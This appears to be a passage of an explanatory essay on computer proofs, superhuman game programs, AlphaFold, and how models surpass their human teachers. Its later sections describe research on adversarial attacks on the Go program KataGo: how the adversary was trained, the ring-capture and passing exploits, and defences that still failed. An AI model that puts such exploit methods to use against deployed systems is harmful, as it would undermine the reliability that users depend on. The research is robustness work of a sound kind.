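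Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer can check a "yes" by solving the problem again. Whether P equals NP is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, which would mean that finding an answer is sometimes much harder than checking one. The question still appears to be open in autumn 2026. Klainerman lists four Millennium problems with claimed breakthroughs from AI-generated work by October, and P versus NP is not among them.

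Proving whether P equals NP would not immediately settle what computers can do in practice. If P equals NP, the methods that count as fast in theory might still need a number of steps equal to the hundredth power of the input's length, which is too many to be useful. If P and NP differ, no method is fast on every instance of the hardest NP problems, but many individual instances may still be easy. Programs can solve some of these by ruling out huge numbers of combinations without checking each one.

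### A satisfiability solver at work

The most general programs of this kind are satisfiability solvers, or SAT solvers. They take a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false, and look for values that meet all the conditions. Any problem in NP can be translated into this form without becoming enormously longer.

A small colouring problem shows how they work. The task is to colour each of the numbers 1 to 5 red or blue so that no sum *a* + *b* = *c* has all its numbers in one colour. The two numbers added may be equal, so 1 + 1 = 2 means that 1 and 2 must have different colours. The solver uses one variable for each number, with "true" meaning red. The sum 1 + 4 = 5 then gives it two conditions: at least one of 1, 4 and 5 is red, and at least one is blue. The solver might proceed like this:

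1. It makes 1 red. This loses nothing, because anyone could swap the two colours throughout.
2. Since 1 + 1 = 2, it makes 2 blue.
3. Since 2 + 2 = 4, it makes 4 red.
4. Since 1 + 3 = 4, and 1 and 4 are red, it makes 3 blue.
5. Since 1 + 4 = 5, and 1 and 4 are red, it makes 5 blue.
6. But 2 + 3 = 5, and all three are now blue, so no colouring exists.

There are 32 ways to colour the numbers 1 to 5 red or blue, and the solver rules them all out after a single choice. The numbers 1 to 4 do have an allowed colouring, with 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue.

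A poor first choice makes the search longer. If the solver starts by making 3 red, nothing follows, so it has to guess again. If it then makes 1 red, 2 must be blue and 4 red, which makes the sum 1 + 3 = 4 all red. The solver adds the condition that 1 and 3 are never both red, then goes back and makes 1 blue. Now 2 must be red, 4 blue and 5 blue, which makes 1 + 4 = 5 all blue. So 3 can't be red, and by symmetry it can't be blue either. With five numbers, the poor choice adds a few lines, but in a large problem the order of the choices can determine whether the search finishes.

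### Colouring Pythagorean triples

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether all the positive whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that they can't. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split this way, but adding 7,825 makes it impossible.

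There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to split 7,825 numbers into two groups, so no computer could try them all. Heule and colleagues removed numbers and triples that couldn't affect the answer, which left 3,745 numbers. Because the two groups are interchangeable, they then put 2,520 in one of them. One solver divided the problem into a million smaller ones, and a second solver worked on those. They estimated that the job would take about 300,000 processor-hours with standard rules for choosing where to split. Heule tuned the rules by hand for this problem, which cut the total to about 35,000 processor-hours, and 800 processor cores finished the job in about two days.

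A valid split of the first 7,824 numbers takes about a second to check. The proof that no split exists for 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes, and a person reading ten bits a second would need about five million years to read it. This difference is typical of NP problems, because a solution can be checked quickly but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that there is no solution.

Heule and colleagues found a partial explanation. After fixing which group 2,520 belongs to, they found that 2,304 of the numbers up to 7,824 each stay in the same group in every valid split. Among them are 5,180 and 5,865, which are always together in one group, and 625 and 7,800, which are always together in the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², 7,825 can't join either group. A person can check this arithmetic with a pocket calculator, but nobody has a proof shorter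 than the search that those four numbers have to be where they are.

In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), another team produced the proof again in a more detailed form that filled 389 terabytes, and checked all million cases with a program that had itself been formally proved correct. The check took 2,608 days of processor time. It did not cover the original translation into logical conditions, but the program that wrote those conditions has only 19 lines, so people can check it by reading it.

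### The four colour theorem

By the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border differ, provided each region is in one piece. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852 after colouring a map of the counties of England, according to Thomas in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*. There are infinitely many maps, so a computer can't prove the theorem by colouring them all.

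Mathematicians avoided this problem by considering a counterexample with as few regions as possible. Such a map can't contain a region with three neighbours. If it did, one could remove the region, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the region back in a colour its neighbours don't use. Mathematicians call an arrangement of regions reducible if an argument like this shows that a smallest counterexample can't contain it. They call a set of arrangements unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable set whose members are all reducible proves the theorem.

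Alfred Kempe thought he had proved the four-color theorem in 1879. *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics* confirms that his set was unavoidable, because every map has a region with two, three, four or five sides. But his argument that a five-sided region is reducible contained a mistake. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a much larger set, which they eventually cut to 1,476 arrangements.

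Appel and Haken used a method invented by the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch to show that the set was unavoidable. In a map where three regions meet at every corner, each region gets a charge equal to six minus its number of sides. By Leonhard Euler's formula, the charges add up to 12. Rules then move charge between neighbouring regions without changing the total, so some region must end up with a positive charge. Appel and Haken went through the ways this could happen and showed that one of their arrangements always appears near such a region. People could check this part by hand, and *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020) records that Haken's daughter, Dorothea Blostein, helped with the checking. They used a computer to show that the arrangements were reducible, which involved about a billion cases.

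Later mathematicians simplified the proof but still needed a computer. In *Reducibility in the Four-Color Theorem* (2014), Robertson, Sanders and colleagues describe their 1997 version, which used 633 arrangements and relied entirely on a computer to prove two lemmas. *An unavoidable set of D-reducible configurations* (2009) uses 2,822 arrangements, all of which can be handled with a simpler kind of reducibility argument, but takes more computer time.

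In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem, which is a proof in a logical language so exact that a program can check every step. The program Coq checked the mathematical argument and the computer calculations together. This removed any reasonable doubt that the theorem is true. But the proof used the same kind of argument as before and did not provide the short explanation that many mathematicians had hoped for, so Thomas's earlier description of the theorem as "not yet fully understood" still applies.

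### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of balls of equal size fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of it. The problem involves infinitely many balls, and each can move by any amount, however small. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998.

The first step in proving the Kepler conjecture was to cut space into cells so that any packing denser than the conjecture allows would be detectable around a single ball. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes a later version that considers at most 15 balls close to a central one. Each nearby ball gets a score of 1 if it touches the central ball, and the score falls to 0 as the ball moves away. The conjecture follows if the scores never add up to more than 12. A computer listed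 all 18,762 patterns of neighbours that might break this limit and ruled out each one by showing that the distances it required were inconsistent.

The proof also needed nearly a thousand inequalities that hold for every value in a continuous range. A computer can prove such inequalities by calculating with intervals. For example, suppose it has to show that *x* is larger than arctan *x* for every *x* between 1 and 2. Over the whole range, *x* is at least 1 and arctan *x* is at most about 1.11, so these bounds don't prove the inequality. If the computer splits the range at 1.5, arctan *x* is at most 0.99 in the lower half, where *x* is at least 1, and at most 1.11 in the upper half, where *x* is at least 1.5. These two calculations prove the inequality for all of the infinitely many numbers in the range. The inequalities in the Kepler proof have up to six variables, and the team divided them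 into more than 23,000 pieces.

The journal appointed twelve referees to check Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that they worked for years until they quit from exhaustion, and the full proof appeared in 2006 without their complete certification. Hales had meanwhile started a project called Flyspeck to produce a formal proof. It took a large international team about 20 person-years and ended in 2014 with about half a million lines of code. Checking the inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours.

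Flyspeck corrected hundreds of small errors in the proof. The most serious one was in a part that people had written, while a bug in one of the original programs had not affected its output. So although the referees had trouble with the computer code, it wasn't necessarily the weakest part of the proof. Hales thinks the weakest part of Flyspeck itself is a statement that someone translated by hand from one proof checker to another.

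Hales and Ferguson put much of their effort into deciding how to cut up space. When Hales prepared the proof for formal checking, the text grew to nearly 600 pages. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way to make the cuts, which shortened the text to about 300 pages but left the computer with more cases and longer calculations.

### Checkers and chess endings

Board games with a finite number of positions don't need this kind of reduction. In 2007 the Canadian computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Schaeffer's team first worked out the result of perfect play from every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. They then searched forward from the opening until every line of play they needed to check reached one of these positions.

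A proof that a player can at least draw can ignore most of the game, because it needs only one reply to each move the opponent might make. The forward search therefore needed only about 10¹⁴ positions. A person who checked one position a second would still need about three million years.

Programmers solve chess endings backwards from mate:

1. They list every position with a given set of pieces and mark those in which one side is already checkmated.
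2. They mark every position from which a player can move to one of these as a win in one move.
3. They mark a position as lost if every move available to the player leads to a win for the opponent.
4. They repeat the last two steps for longer and longer wins until nothing changes. The positions left unmarked are draws.

Computing tables of chess endings requires no judgment about chess, but the tables have corrected expert opinion. Chess books had long taught that a king and knight could usually hold out against a king and two bishops. In the 1980s, the American programmer Ken Thompson computed tables showing that the bishops win from most positions, though it can take 66 moves. Researchers in Moscow completed tables for all endings with seven pieces in 2012, and these include a forced mate that takes 549 moves.

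Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions, so the method soon becomes impractical. The seven-piece tables cover hundreds of trillions of positions, and the whole game of chess has about 10⁴⁴. Nobody knows whether perfect play from the starting position leads to a win or a draw.

### The fifth busy beaver number

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented a competition for Turing machines. Each machine starts on a tape filled with zeros, can write only 0 and 1, and has the same number of states as its competitors. The winner is the machine that has the most 1s on its tape when it stops. Radó also defined the largest number of steps that any machine with that many states takes before it stops, now commonly called the busy beaver number. Machines that never stop don't count. No algorithm can compute the busy beaver number for every number of states, because such an algorithm would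 also solve the halting problem. One could run any machine for that many steps, and if it hadn't stopped by then, it never would.

Individual values can still be found, although experts have been pessimistic about them. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) quotes Radó's 1963 remark that the case of four states seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a solution in 1983, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the value for five states. An online collaboration proved in 2024 that it is 47,176,870.

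A person doing one step a second could follow the longest-running machine to the end in about eighteen months. The hard part was showing that every other five-state machine either stops sooner or never stops. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines. The collaboration reduced this number to 181,385,789 by starting with an empty table of rules and adding a rule only when a machine needed it, which avoided separately checking machines that differ only in rules they never use.

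Running a machine can't prove that it never stops, so members of the collaboration wrote programs they called deciders, each of which could recognise many machines that run for ever. A typical decider searches for a set of situations that includes the starting one, includes none in which the machine stops, and is one the machine can never leave. If the decider finds such a set, the machine must run for ever.

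None of the deciders could settle thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a repeating pattern. A supercomputer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need more than 10²⁶ years to get that far, so people had to find a way to describe the machine's behaviour without running every step. Another, Skelet #17, did not fit any known classification, and *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) proved that it never stops.

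Hundreds of people took part. Most contributors had no academic position, and some stayed anonymous. One anonymous member, mxdys, combined the group's work with new ideas to write a formal proof that Coq can now check in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

Blanchard and colleagues continue the tradition by predicting that nobody will ever prove the value for six states, but they have a better reason than their predecessors did. One six-state machine, which they call Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down. It stops only if it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Rough probability estimates suggest that it will almost certainly never stop, but nobody knows how to prove this, and the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult problem about a similar sequence. Gödel's theorem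 implies that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can't settle the value for 748 states. So although the problem at first has too many steps for a person, no fixed set of rules can solve it for every number of states.

### Whether this is only fast clerical work

The computers in these examples arguably did only what a large staff of clerks could have done. People found the unavoidable sets, the way to cut up space and most of the tricks for showing that machines never stop, and the computers worked through the cases. Klainerman adds that a proof that works only because a machine can check a huge number of cases may establish a fact but give little insight into why it is true.

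People supplied most of the ideas behind these computer proofs, although a SAT solver also works out new conditions that nobody gave it and uses them to decide what to skip. That doesn't mean people could have done without the computers. The search for the Pythagorean triples proof took 35,000 processor-hours. At a billion steps a second, that is about 10¹⁷ steps, which would take one clerk about four billion years at one step a second.

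The searches were too long for people without computers to finish in practice, but they were possible in principle, because a person could have taken each step. Nobody has solved any of these problems without a computer so far. It is harder to show that people can't solve them without one, because someone might find a proof that avoids the search. This has happened with the board game Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. In the 1940s the mathematician John Nash showed in a few lines that the first player can always win on a board of any size. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, because an extra piece never hurts. So the second player has no winning strategy, and since the game can't end in a draw, the first player must have one. Heule and colleagues ask whether their theorem has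 a human-readable proof too, and nobody has shown that it doesn't.

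## Answers better than any person's, without a proof

The searches that settled checkers and the Pythagorean triples problem also proved their answers right. Most chess and Go programs choose better moves than any person, but they don't prove that those moves are good. The main evidence is that programs which play such moves keep winning. Similarly, people who rely on a predicted protein structure often know how well the program did on other proteins but have no separate check on this one.

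### What "superhuman" means

A system is superhuman at a task if its measured results are better than those of the best people. Any particular answer it gives may still be wrong. A system can also be superhuman at a game that no one has solved. Schaeffer's team solved checkers, but chess is still unsolved, even though programs have been superhuman at it for decades.

The usual measure of skill in games is the Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. A player rated *d* points below an opponent is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of the points, or about one in eleven when the gap is 400. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has passed 3,900, while Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The formula gives the best human about one win in 1,600 games against it. Nobody measured this directly, since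 a rating that high can only come from games between programs.

A superhuman player can still be far from perfect. In 2017 AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, 3–0. Ke said afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts. Under the usual scoring Go has no draws, so with perfect play the same colour always wins. If each program played each colour in half the games, AlphaGo Master had the winning colour in fifty games and won at most eleven of them, so it must have lost from a winning position at least 39 times.

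### Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaZero

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules that its designers had largely written and adjusted by hand. In the second game it built up an advantage and left Kasparov no counterplay, which surprised him so much that he accused the IBM team of cheating. He resigned that game in a position where analysts soon found what looked like a draw. If they were right, Deep Blue beat the world champion in that game despite mistakes in its last moves.

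AlphaGo learned Go partly from human games and partly through self-play, or playing against copies of itself. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a human would play it about once in 10,000 times.

AlphaGo won that game, but players often win despite a poor move, so the result is weak evidence that move 37 was good. Stronger programs can now assess the position, but trust in their assessment also rests on a track record, although a better one, rather than a proof. Lee won the fourth game after an unexpected move of his own that AlphaGo answered badly.

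AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in late 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. It won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs.

### AlphaFold and the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Experimenters can measure the shape with X-rays or electron microscopes, but a difficult protein can take years. Nobody can work out the shape in detail just by reading the sequence of amino acids, so a program's predictions are compared with laboratory measurements rather than with human predictions.

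DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 starts from a protein's sequence and those of related proteins in other species. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network trained on measured structures uses such clues to calculate where the atoms go, and gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces part of this success to the databases and methods for comparing sequences that biologists built in the 1990s and 2000s.

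The main test is CASP, a contest held every two years. Its organisers collect sequences whose structures experimenters have measured, or will soon measure, but have not published. Teams send in predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements. The usual score is the percentage of amino acids that lie within a set distance of their measured position, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a small atom. A prediction that placed 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% of the amino acids within those distances would score about 84.

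At the CASP14 contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2's predictions of protein structures had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and 87 on the hardest group of proteins. Researchers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. The scores are unusually good evidence because the answers were still secret, so no team could have fitted its program to them.

An experimenter can also test one prediction at a time. X-rays passing through a crystal of the protein produce a pattern of spots, and a computer can calculate the pattern that the predicted shape would produce. If the prediction is badly wrong, the two patterns won't match. Packing molecules into a crystal can bend them slightly, so a small mismatch doesn't always mean the prediction is wrong.

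AlphaFold 2 does worst on proteins that have no single shape. Many proteins contain stretches with no fixed shape, and others switch between two or more shapes, of which the program may give only one. It is often unreliable at predicting the effect of changing a single amino acid, which can ruin a protein, and it has less evidence to use when a protein has few known relatives. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions. It sometimes predicts an orderly structure for a region that has none, or produces the mirror image of the correct molecule.

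The AlphaFold database now holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Experimenters have published roughly a quarter of a million structures and add some 15,000 a year. At that rate, 200 million would take them about 13,000 years. They could measure many of the structures one by one, but the whole collection is out of practical reach, so nobody will ever check most of the predictions.

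In 2026 King still calls AlphaFold 2 the most prominent success of AI prediction in science, and says weather forecasting and protein design, among other fields, use comparable methods. He doesn't count prediction alone as doing science, because people chose the problem, the training data and the measure of success. This is a fair point about who deserves credit for the discovery, but a biologist who needs a structure mostly wants to know whether it's right.

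### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If a program plays better than people because it has better ideas, people might be able to learn them. Some of AlphaZero's ideas are already familiar. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that the values inside its network accurately predict many human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different chess network of grandmaster strength. It found that the early stages of processing matched human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but that accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the later stages, which do more to produce the strong play.

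Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the unfamiliar ideas. As AlphaZero considers a position, it compares many possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and some that it rated lower, and recorded the activity of the network at each position along the way. They treated a concept as a direction in that activity, a list of weights *v*, and looked for the simplest list that satisfied

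*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*,

where *z*⁺ is the activity along the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ the activity along a worse one. "Simplest" here means that the sizes of the weights add up to as little as possible, which leaves most of them at zero. A direction that meets these conditions is never weaker in the good plan than in the bad one, so it may capture part of what makes the plan good. For plans whose point is to prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

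Most directions found this way are probably useless, so Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if training on examples of it improved another program's play in relevant positions, and if it drew on patterns more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. To see where such patterns might exist, they ran 17,184 positions through the network and counted the independent directions that its activity covered. In two late layers, AlphaZero's games covered more directions than grandmasters' games did.

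In one example, White has a queen and rooks lined up against a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to the back rank and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep the advantage. The researchers found the concept hard to name without oversimplifying it. Their best attempt was roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board".

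They then worked with four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions. A 2023 preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, reports that each player worked through 36 to 48 puzzles. The grandmasters first tried some positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and finally tried new positions. They chose AlphaZero's move more often after the teaching than before, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind the moves.

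The experiment had four players, with a few dozen puzzles each, so practice or easier positions could explain part of the gain. The scoring also used AlphaZero's own choice as the right answer, so the experiment measured agreement with AlphaZero, which is only indirect evidence of better chess. It also can't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero has learned, because the researchers had discarded the concepts that were hard to teach. The result does show that a superhuman program can contain ideas that experts had missed and can learn from examples. Pierucci and colleagues separate such ideas, which people were unlikely to have but can grasp once they see them, from distinctions that no human concept could express.

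### How professional Go players changed

Go provides much more evidence. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each player's move and after the move the program would have made instead, which required generating 58 billion hypothetical game patterns. Human decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that had not been recorded before in the same situation, and these novel moves became associated with better decisions.

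*Computers and chess masters* describes a separate analysis by Choi and colleagues that measured the change. Move quality, presumably measured as estimated chance of winning, had been fairly stable until a free program of this kind came out in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years at a gain of about two points. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

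The players' improvement could have had other causes, such as better coaching. The best evidence against that comes from Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. The army group was small, so it could have improved modestly without the result being significant, but the contrast suggests that the programs made the difference.

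The measurement is also partly circular. A program judged the human moves, and since 2017 human moves have become much more like those of such programs, so the scores would have risen even if players had merely memorised the machine's moves. This may not matter much in Go, because a copied move wins as many points as an original one if the player can follow it up. It matters more for understanding, because a professional who has memorised an opening from a program has better answers than before but may have no better idea why they work. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls games a rare case of machine-discovered strategies changing how people solve problems, so the same may not happen in other fields.

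### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

The best reason for doubting a superhuman record also comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an adversary program by having it play repeatedly against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player, but it could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies while planning its moves.

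Their first adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the strict scoring rules that computer Go uses. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo moved without looking ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

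So the researchers trained another adversary, which found a flaw in KataGo's play itself. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. A human player would see the danger much earlier.

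The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions, which can take more than an hour a move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Yet the adversary plays Go badly. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs far weaker than those professionals, so a single rating scale can't represent these results.

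People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players used similar attacks to beat several other top programs.

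### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded quickly, and from December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games started with the attack already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, even against a version that examined only 32 positions a move. But after further training against the repaired program, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games in which KataGo examined about 4,000 positions a move.

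Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own, which had continued with more positions added. For the second, they put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat it and it then learned to beat that adversary. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the older design was to blame. Then they trained new adversaries against each:

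| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from taking one back. The other attacks all used rings. Tseng and colleagues note that people find the differences between these rings subtle and the rings all about equally easy to defend against, whereas the programs had to learn almost every variation separately.

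Each defence made attacks harder, and protecting a program against any one known attack took little computation. The adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the defended program examined about 4,000 positions, although a different adversary did well against far deeper search. A large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a program that no adversary could beat with little computation. None of the three defences came close to that, and because the new network failed as well, the researchers suspect that the training is at fault. A program that plays only opponents of its own strength and style may rarely meet the positions that expose its weaknesses.

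### What a track record supports

Professionals who play ordinary Go against KataGo still lose, so these defeats don't show that it was never superhuman. But a claim of superhuman performance needs to name the opponents and the conditions, because results against one kind of opponent may reveal very little about results against another.

Even under fixed conditions, a perfect record can't rule out a small rate of failure. A program that loses 0.3% of its games has about a 5% chance of winning 1,000 in a row. The more serious problem is that the next case may not resemble the earlier ones. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years before the attack, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw. More games of the same kind would probably not have exposed it. KataGo's confidence didn't help either, because it was high in the positions that the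 network misjudged.

A good record on a blind test should carry over fairly well to natural proteins that resemble those in the test, because proteins don't look for weaknesses in AlphaFold. King makes the same point about science in general, saying that nature may be hard to understand but isn't trying to deceive anyone.

A program's overall accuracy is a less reliable guide when people search for the answers that score best. Suppose a designer generates a million possible proteins and keeps those that a program scores highly. If one in 100,000 deserves a high score and one in 10,000 gets it by mistake, the designer keeps ten good designs and a hundred bad ones, although the program was wrong about only 0.01% of the candidates. Selecting for high scores also selects the program's mistakes, much as a deliberate attack would. So designers make their best candidates in the laboratory and test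 them before relying on them.

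## What a machine needs to go beyond its human teachers

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text that people wrote, so training adjusts it to produce what a person would probably have written, including the mistakes. Even a model that did this perfectly would seem to be limited to answering as well as the people it learned from, though it could answer faster.

A machine that learns from people can still surpass them. A model learns from a huge number of people, who make different mistakes, so it can avoid errors that any one of them would make. A system can also search for answers that none of them wrote down, and learn from the ones that turn out to be right. AlphaZero learned from the rules alone, without any human games.

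### Pooling imperfect experts

Suppose eleven judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are. The chance that exactly *k* judges are right is C(11, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(11−*k*), where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from eleven. For six to eleven judges, the chances are about 22.1%, 23.6%, 17.7%, 8.9%, 2.7% and 0.4%. These add up to about 75%, so the majority is right more often than any single judge. With 101 such judges, it would be right about 98% of the time.

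The judges have to make different mistakes for this to work. If they all learned the same error from the same textbook, a vote would only repeat it. They also have to be right more often than not. If eleven judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only about 25% of the time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed in *Transcendence* (2024) that a model trained only to imitate can benefit from this kind of vote. They trained small language models on human chess games from the website Lichess, leaving out players above a chosen rating. The models received only the written moves and the results, not the rules or a view of the board. One model trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and another on games by players rated up to 1,300, yet both played at around 1,500.

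The models did this only when they chose their moves in a particular way. A language model gives a probability to each possible next move. If it picks moves with exactly those probabilities, it plays as if a randomly chosen teacher made each move. Zhang and colleagues proved that under their assumptions such a model can't beat its best teacher, because its average result is the average of its teachers' results.

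Lowering a setting called the temperature changes this. A temperature of *t* raises each probability to the power 1/*t*, then rescales them to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.1, probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% become about 79%, 21% and less than 1%. When the temperature is close to zero, the model always chooses the most popular move, which amounts to a majority vote. Weak players blunder in different ways, so a blunder is rarely the most popular move. Lowering the temperature improved the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions.

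A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did no better than its teachers. The researchers suspect this is because its training games were less varied, and they did find less variety in the moves. They also warn that removing errors in this way does not show that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. The first two models outplayed their teachers but still did not outplay good chess players, since a rating of 1,500 is ordinary.

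In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues studied pooling with invented facts about fictional people and places. They trained a small language model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of the facts. The model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Pooling worked even though each expert was usually wrong, because the errors were scattered across many possible wrong answers while the correct answers agreed.

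Specialists can also help a model even when they share other people's mistakes about subjects outside their own fields. If lawyers write more about law and cryptographers more about cryptography, the model mostly learns each subject from those who know it. It may also combine what they know. If one expert knows which town a person was born in and another knows which country that town is in, a model that learned from both could name the country of birth when neither expert could. This comes closest to discovery, but the training text already contained all the facts the model needed.

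### Self-play with tree search

AlphaZero uses search to improve on its own first guesses, and then trains on the improved moves. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move, along with an estimate of the result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program then does the following:

1. It explores possible continuations, about 800 times for each move in training, and each time follows promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined yet.
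2. The network evaluates the new position, and the program updates the average value of every move that led there.
3. The program plays a move that the search visited often.
4. After the game, training shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search preferred, and its estimates towards the actual result.

During the search, the program follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*).

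Here *Q* is the move's average value so far, *P* is the probability the network gave it, *N* is the number of visits to the position, *n* is the number of visits to the move, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. A favourite move with a probability of 60%, an average value of 0.1 and 99 visits scores 0.1 + 0.06 = 0.16. An untried move with a probability of 5% scores 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the search tries it next. If the move turns out well, its average rises and the search keeps returning to it, so the program can discover that an unlikely move is good.

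The network usually plays better with search than without it, so it can improve by imitating the moves the search chooses. In tests of AlphaGo Zero, which learned in much the same way, the network was rated 3,055 without search and the full program 5,185. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate professionals. This network predicted professional moves better than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training.

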